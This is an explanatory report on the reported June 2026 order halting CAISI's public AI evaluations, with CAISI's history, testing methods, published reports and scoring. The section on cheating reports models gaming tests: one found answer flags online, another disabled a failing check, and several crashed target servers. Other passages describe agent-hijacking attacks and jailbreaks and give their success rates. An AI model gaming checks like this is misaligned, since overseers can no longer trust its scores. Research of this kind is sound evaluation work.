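# The June 2026 White House order to stop publishing CAISI's AI model evaluations

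## What is CAISI, and how does it test AI models?

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and the halt was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI.

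CAISI is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It mainly studies frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Most of its work is evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how well it refuses harmful requests, or how easily someone can subvert it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

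The unit began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of his 2023 executive order on AI. That order also invoked the Defense Production Act to require companies that trained the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The institute itself had no such power, so it worked with companies that agreed to take part.

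In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor 2026), Jake Taylor, a physicist by background who helped set up the federal effort at NIST in 2023, describes its consortium of more than 200 organizations as a success. The consortium developed shared norms on child safety, biodefense and ways of tracing synthetic media to its origin. Taylor thinks the effort put its evaluators in the wrong place. He wanted them working inside and alongside the AI companies, but the team had neither the money nor the access. He compares the result to a chip factory that tests a wafer only at the end of the production line, and so learns that the wafer failed without learning which step spoiled it.

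On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The institute kept its testing role, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made testing the center of the new mandate. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign systems for their capabilities and for backdoors or other covert malicious behavior, help industry write voluntary standards, and resist foreign regulation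 that the U.S. government considered burdensome.

The mandate calls for unclassified evaluations, which makes publication possible, but nothing in it requires CAISI to publish its findings. CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the duties almost word for word, again without requiring publication.

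### The agreements with developers

CAISI can test unreleased American models because their developers voluntarily give it access. On August 29, 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced the first such agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

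Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic as CAISI's partners on May 5, 2026. The new agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as other research, and allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

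One benefit to companies is expertise. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company regularly tests its own models, but testing for national security risks depends on knowledge held by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft and NIST planned to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, which probe a model for unexpected behavior and ways it could be misused.

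Later in May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Several of the Chinese models that CAISI has assessed are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run the models. CAISI can test these models without an agreement or the developer's cooperation, but only after they are released.

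### How an evaluation before release works

The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, then published a long technical report that describes the procedure in unusual detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model is now long out of date and CAISI's methods have no doubt changed, but the order of the steps is still a good guide to how CAISI tests models.

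Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to the model for a limited period, often in a different version from the one the public will get. NIST explained in 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests). The early version of o1 likewise lacked the full set of protections planned for release. Removing safeguards lets testers find out what the model knows. If a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns only that the refusal works, and someone may later find a way around it.

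The testers then set the model tasks. For o1 these covered biology, cyber abilities and the development of software and AI. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three techniques:

- In question answering, the model answers questions on a technical subject. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct ones checks the grading.
- In agent tasks, the model works toward a goal in a virtual environment, using software tools.
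- In qualitative probing, a scientific expert watches the model at work and forms a judgment of its strengths and limits.

Agent tasks need the most elaborate setup. For its cyber tests, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant has to find and exploit a weakness to get a hidden piece of text, the "flag", and submit it as proof. The testers' software sent o1 a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in a sealed-off virtual computer. The software then added the output to the record and sent everything back for the next step. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or reached 100 messages.

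Before the full run, staff tried the tests on a smaller development set and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might limit the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and environments, ran the full set, fixed some of the remaining bugs and ran it again. These fixes can change the results. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and an evaluation that left those problems alone would have measured its difficulty using the test software as much as its skill at hacking.

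Each model attempted each Cybench challenge ten times. Pass@1 is the average success rate over single attempts, and Pass@10 is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The two can differ greatly. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Pass@10 is arguably the more informative measure for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again if it did not.

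On Pass@10, o1 scored 45%, against 35% for the best of the institute's comparison models. The testers calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tasks. This gives about 8 percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks, so the ten-point lead alone is not overwhelming evidence that o1 is better. The lead looks more solid given that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

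Specialists from the institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read the transcripts of the cyber tests. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, while CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, deals with threats to the country's physical and digital infrastructure. The specialists gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the results implied for real attacks. So the NSA and CISA were already contributing to the unit's evaluations in 2024, well before the 2026 disputes over who should run AI testing.

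The developer receives the findings first. OpenAI received the initial results on o1 before it released the model. When CAISI later found security flaws in one of OpenAI's products, the company fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Other agencies have access to the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. Agency staff may also take part in the evaluations.

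A public report, if there is one, is the last step. The report on o1 appeared on December 18, 2024, thirteen days after the model's release, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's list of CAISI publications contains far fewer reports on particular models, so most of the testing was already not public before the June order.

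### What the results can and cannot do

A model does not pass or fail an evaluation of this kind. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take their results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. They had measured a few abilities, over a short period, with methods that were still changing. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and users with more time would probably find better ways to get work out of the model. For these reasons, the scores are more likely to understate than overstate what a model can do. The risk from a model depends on who uses it and how well potential targets can defend themselves, as well as on its abilities.

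CAISI also cannot block a release. Transformer noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, and that no statute sets out its current responsibilities. A developer could release a model despite an alarming report, or stop providing models altogether. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. CAISI can do something like the first two, provided that the developer gives it access to the model.

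This dependence also limits what the testers can examine. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security nonprofit, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks that vendors manage inside the "black box" of frontier models. He wants regulators to look inside. A few weeks of access to a finished model, even one without safeguards, gives testers far less than that.

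The government has stronger tools than CAISI does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral role in that decision. CAISI's own influence depends on whether people find its results convincing. Developers and officials can receive those results privately, but outside researchers can see them only if they are published, as can companies deciding which model to buy.

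Two other parts of the government had moved into AI security by the time of the June order. Around the end of April 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Cairncross heads, held meetings with technology and cybersecurity companies about the dangers of advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Treasury, the government's finance department, gained a formal role on June 2, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. That order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, but not CAISI, jointly responsible for setting up a classified process for testing AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

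## What was CAISI told to do in June 2026, and how is it known?

Nearly everything the public knows about the June order comes from one Wall Street Journal story, Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow," published a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The story is credible, and nobody in the government seems to have denied it in the six months since, but nobody has officially confirmed it. Some of what people now repeat as fact is guesswork.

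### The Journal's account

Ramkumar relied on unnamed sources, whom Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described as "multiple people familiar with the matter". That means at least two people, who may have received the instruction themselves or only heard about it from colleagues.

Gizmodo summarized the story in more detail the next day. Officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Their complaint is part of a wider dispute over who should test AI.

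Gizmodo calls Cairncross "one of the officials" who gave the instruction and does not name the others. The same passage mentions Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but only as someone who gained from the executive order. Gizmodo does not say that Bessent helped to silence CAISI, though readers could easily come away with that impression.

Neither Gizmodo nor Hsiao gives a date for the instruction. It most likely came between June 2, when Trump signed the executive order, and June 9, because the pause was tied to carrying out the executive order. It could have come earlier, though, since the executive order was in preparation for some time and Trump postponed signing it.

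The reason for the instruction is also uncertain. According to Gizmodo, it came "amid growing concern" that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. "Amid" only means that the two happened at the same time. That concern may well have motivated the officials, and the link to an executive order about cybersecurity makes this more plausible. But an official who wanted CAISI to play a smaller part in AI testing would also have had a reason to keep its reports out of view, and the published summaries do not show which motive mattered more.

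### Has anyone confirmed it?

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's plans for AI was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies were contributing. This neither confirms nor denies the story, and would make more sense as an answer to a question about which agencies test AI than to one about whether CAISI may publish. Huston's failure to deny the story counts only slightly in its favor, because press offices often refuse to discuss internal instructions whether or not a report about them is accurate. The White House and CAISI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's requests for comment.

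Many later accounts mention the order, but most of them are based on Ramkumar, so their number can make the order look better confirmed than it is. For instance, a letter from Senator Ted Budd to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, cites the Journal for "reports" of the order (Budd, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent a similar letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). He wrote that "public reporting" indicated that CAISI had been blocked from publishing, and cited the Journal and Transformer.

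Transformer states outright that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, but does not say how it knows. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the unit was still testing frontier models and doing research. Their accounts separately support the Journal's claim that internal work continued, but do not help establish who told CAISI to stop publishing, or in what terms.

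The Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". A reporter could conclude this from the lack of new reports on NIST's website, without inside knowledge of an order. The statement is also too sweeping, since CAISI did publish some assessments after June. The story cites its two anonymous sources, both former government officials, for a different claim, that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

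Both letters gave the government a chance to correct the public account. Budd wrote to one of the officials who had reportedly given the instruction. Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports and wanted an answer by September 1. No reply to either letter appears to be public. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center, the White House instead sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a forthcoming report on risks.

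No written text of the order has come to light, and there may not be one, since officials could have given the instruction in a meeting or over the phone. If a document does exist, it could be difficult to obtain. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary framework, the arrangement for giving the government early access to new models. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents anyway. The dispute suggests how the same office might treat a request for the June order, though it is not evidence about the order itself.

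Officials very likely told CAISI to hold back at least some of its reports. A major newspaper reported this from several sources, and the people best placed to rebut it have had repeated opportunities to do so. The exact terms are much less certain, because the public knows them only through journalists' paraphrases of what unnamed people remembered or chose to disclose.

### Confusion with the executive order

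The June order is separate from Executive Order 14409, and confusing the two is the most common mistake. In *Recent Changes to AI Model Oversight*, Miller (2026) tells investors that CAISI stopped reporting its findings after the executive order, and then that "this directive" moved oversight from CAISI to a classified system run by national security agencies. A reader would naturally conclude that Trump had signed a ban on publication.

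The descriptions of what he signed do not support this. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, covers a request that developers voluntarily share certain new models with the government, a framework for evaluating risks, and a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order's lack of transparency but calls it "a cybersecurity measure" on its face. Neither lists a ban on publishing CAISI's work. The timing also counts against the idea, because officials would not have needed to tell CAISI to stop publishing if the executive order had already forbidden it.

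One provision of the executive order may have contributed to the confusion. Budd explains that it lets the NSA director decide when to share certain assessments with AI developers and researchers. These assessments come from the new classified benchmarking process, which measures models' cyber abilities. CAISI's own evaluations are separate and also cover subjects such as biology and censorship.

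Miller's claim that oversight moved away from CAISI is also doubtful. CAISI never had the power to approve or block a model, so it had little authority to transfer, and it kept its testing work. According to the Journal's sources, some officials complained that a second group had been set up to do what CAISI already did.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) makes a different mistake by crediting CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". CAISI had completed that many but published far fewer, so the error makes the order look like a bigger change than it was.

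### What the reports leave open

It is unclear whether the order was meant to be temporary. Gizmodo's article says CAISI was told to "pause" its reports, while the line under the headline says "stop". Hsiao also wrote "stop", Budd "cease" and Khanna "blocked". The harsher words may only be paraphrase. The later accounts also omit the reported link between the halt and the executive order.

Even a pause could last a long time, depending on what counts as carrying out the executive order. One natural time to end the pause would be August 2026, when the administration completed the voluntary framework. But the order also tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarking process, and officials could cite the duty to maintain it, which has no end date, for as long as they wanted to keep the pause in place. When Khanna wrote in mid-August, no one had publicly announced that the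 pause was over.

It is also unclear which models the order covered. Hsiao refers to "leading AI models" and Gizmodo to CAISI's model reviews, and neither distinguishes American models from foreign ones. The concern about Mythos fits American models best. CAISI often tests those before release and with their safeguards reduced, so its findings may include dangerous abilities that outsiders have had no chance to discover. Anyone with suitable hardware can run similar tests on a Chinese open-weight model.

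The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Khanna quotes, had already directed CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". A total ban on publishing would have been hard to reconcile with that policy, though "as appropriate" gives officials wide discretion.

Budd seems to have worried that the order covered Chinese models. Much of his case for publication rests on CAISI's reports about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which he said help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Yet in July CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Perhaps the order never applied to Chinese models, or officials made an exception, or the pause had lapsed by then. The first explanation is the simplest, but the published accounts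 of the order don't rule out the other two.

Khanna's letter raises a narrower possibility, that officials allowed CAISI's reports to appear but kept some subjects out of them. He cites press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on content manipulation, such as propaganda and censorship. But he does not cite any instruction to remove the subject, and CAISI might equally have dropped it for its own reasons, such as a staff shortage.

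It is also unclear whether the order covers papers on methods. CAISI writes about how to design and run evaluations, and none of the accounts mentions this work. Budd describes the order as covering "findings from testing and evaluating frontier AI models". Read literally, that would leave CAISI free to publish a paper on, say, how to grade a model's answers. But methods and findings are hard to separate in practice. The 2024 report on o1 included both its methods and the model's scores, and a paper that proposes a new test usually shows how real models performed on it.

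It is also unclear from the accounts whether developers may publish what CAISI tells them. A company can describe outside testing in its system card, the document about a model's abilities and risks that it issues with a release. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The order could explain that difference, but so could UK AISI's much larger staff and budget. Transformer presents the comparison as evidence that UK AISI has been better at this work.

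### Could the White House give such an order?

CAISI formally reports through NIST to Lutnick, who reports to the president. Cairncross's office, ONCD, is outside that chain of command. Congress created ONCD in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate policy across agencies. The act did not change the authority of department heads. On paper, then, Cairncross could ask CAISI to stop publishing, but he probably could not order it to on his own authority.

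This may have made little practical difference. Lutnick could have halted the reports himself, since neither a statute nor his 2025 mandate required CAISI to publish them. If he or the head of NIST agreed to Cairncross's request, the halt became an ordinary management decision within the department. The president could also have ordered it, directly or through his staff. The published accounts do not say whether any of this happened, and the officials Gizmodo does not identify may have included some from Commerce.

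The two letters reflect the uncertainty about who was responsible. Budd addressed his to Cairncross and Kratsios in the White House and only copied Lutnick, while Khanna wrote to Lutnick. According to a later Associated Press report, the White House asked the center's staff in the autumn to start reporting to it informally, so there was probably no regular arrangement of that kind in June.

A law requiring CAISI to publish could have made such an instruction harder to give, since it would have bound Lutnick as well as Cairncross. On June 25, the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill probably would not have required publication, though. Transformer describes it as mainly letting CAISI continue its existing work, with more stability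 and a little more money.

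## What had CAISI published before the order?

By June 2026 CAISI had published much less than many accounts of the order suggest. NIST's website appears to have only five reports on specific AI models from before the order. Two, from late 2024, are about American models, and the other three, from September 2025 onward, are about Chinese ones. CAISI had also published research on testing methods, some of which includes results for American models.

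### The figure of "more than 40"

The Standing's mistaken count of published evaluations probably comes from the announcement of the May 2026 agreements, in which NIST wrote that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations".

The word "such" may limit the figure to evaluations done under CAISI's agreements with developers, which the previous sentence describes. CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight Chinese model, so tests of those models may not be counted. If the figure covers only work under the agreements, at most two of the evaluations led to a full public report, both from when the unit was still the AI Safety Institute. If it covers everything, about five did. An exact ratio would mean little, because NIST does not define an evaluation and one report can cover several models.

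Some findings on American models came out through their developers instead, who chose what to disclose. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the two companies' blogs, where the companies described security improvements made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. According to OpenAI, CAISI had by then spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models in cyber, chemistry and biology.

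CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include scores for American models, for comparison. For example, its report on a Moonshot AI model includes scores for the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Tests of American models

The first public report came out on November 19, 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model it covered, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, slightly below the best comparison model's 35%. It did much worse than human experts on most biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software. US AISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. These got past the model's built-in safeguards in most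 cases.

The report on OpenAI's o1 followed a month later, and the two institutes' cyber results differed. The American testers found that o1 scored ten points higher than the best comparison model, but the British testers, who used a partly private set of 47 challenges, found that it scored ten points lower on those at "apprentice" level, 36% to 46%, according to NIST. Both institutes warned that small differences may be noise, but the choice of challenges could clearly affect the ranking, which someone who saw only one institute's results would not have known.

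In January 2025 the unit's technical staff published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a model from its task by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. The tests used agents that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. American and British testers then designed attacks for this model, and the best of those worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in developing it. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

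A model that resists last year's attacks may therefore still be easy to hijack. In early 2026, CAISI helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

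### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its first report on Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

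NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

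These results matter most to a company that wants to build a product on DeepSeek. They are less informative about a determined attacker, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which came out after the order, makes this point about open-weight models in general.

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to do the same work. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

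Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as a national victory, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The security results give that warning some support, but they apply to three models from one company. In its announcement, NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

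### Models that cheat

Around the beginning of December 2025, CAISI published research by Hamin and Edelman that cast some doubt on its own earlier scores. They define cheating as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. They built a tool that uses a language model to search old transcripts for suspicious behavior, and people then checked every successful case it found.

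Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer. GPT-5, for instance, searched the web for write-ups of Cybench challenges, found a flag in one and submitted it. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. One model had to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but disabled the check instead.

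Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It occurred in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, at least 0.1% of transcripts involved successful cheating by contamination and at least 0.2% by gaming. The rate was much higher, 4.8%, on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws. Several models crashed the target server by flooding it with data instead of using the flaw. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. According to CAISI, every model tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, and none guessed correctly.

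Every model that CAISI names as having cheated successfully is American, so cheating may have slightly inflated the American lead over DeepSeek. It probably doesn't explain much of that lead. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%, a gap of 30 points, while the average cheating rate was 4.8%, though the rate for a particular model could be higher.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

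Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published a short report on December 12. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones.

The report calls Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. These are odd examples, because Kimi's gains were largest in those areas. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, 14 points more than V3.1, and gained about seven points on each of two mathematics tests. On the one based on the Stanford Math Tournament, it scored 93.1%, narrowly beating GPT-5. On Cybench, however, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks in the cheating study, and if CAISI used the same version here, the 14-point gain is only about two tasks.

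The censorship results depended heavily on language. When CAISI asked its questions in Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, about as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi agreed with 7% in English, and CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluation in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these figures are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

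Few people seemed to be using the model. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI's last report before the order covered DeepSeek's V4 Pro and came out on May 1, 2026, about a week after the model's release. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

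| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | none | 46% |
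| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Most of its shortfall comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's own report included none of these benchmarks, which largely explains why the company and CAISI reached such different conclusions.

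The cost result from the previous September had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The May report has no results on censorship, hijacking or jailbreaks. Khanna complained that findings on propaganda and censorship had disappeared from CAISI's latest evaluations. CAISI had already left them out of the May report, more than a month before news of the order broke, so the order may not be why they were missing later.

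### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

The overall scores in the last row of the table come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

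A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Nobody can observe either number directly, so CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A task is rated difficult if able models fail it, and a model is rated able if it does better than expected given the difficulty of its tasks. The main advantage is that CAISI can compare models that took different tests, because 60% on a hard set can count for more than 80% on an easy one. The May calculation used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the five subject areas.

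The scores are easiest to understand through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings, and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.16 to 1 (the square root of ten), or about a 76% chance. On a harder task that the first model has a 10% chance of solving, the model 400 points higher has about a 53% chance.

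A lead of about 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. Its probability of solving the task roughly triples only if the weaker model almost always fails, since a 50% chance cannot triple. News coverage can easily confuse odds with probability. Hong, a reporter for Digital Today, wrote that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, the previous best Chinese model, and that this made it three times more likely to solve a task.

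By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, and the error ranges of their scores overlap, so CAISI had good reason to treat the two models as similar. The example also describes a single task, while benchmarks mix easy and hard ones. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, but its lead on the three benchmarks where V4 Pro fell short is 14 to 17 percentage points, well below the 26 the example might suggest.

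The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. This is doubtful for V4 Pro, which did about as well as the best American models in mathematics but much worse at hacking. The overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets, and weighting them equally is a convention. A company that needs a model for mathematics would do better to look at the separate results.

### Criticism of the V4 Pro study

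The estimate of an eight-month lag rests partly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. CAISI designed one of them, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and has not made it public. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public either, but they come from an independent body, the ARC Prize Foundation. Keeping such tasks private is reasonable because if a developer trains a model on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. But readers have to trust that CAISI designed PortBench well and scored it fairly.

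More is known about CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 challenges on a hacking platform developed by Arizona State University and later described as public. But CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the test using item response theory, so the report's only new cyber result for V4 Pro depends partly on that statistical model.

CAISI took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It ran V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. These steps make deliberate manipulation less plausible, but they do not show whether PortBench is a good test.

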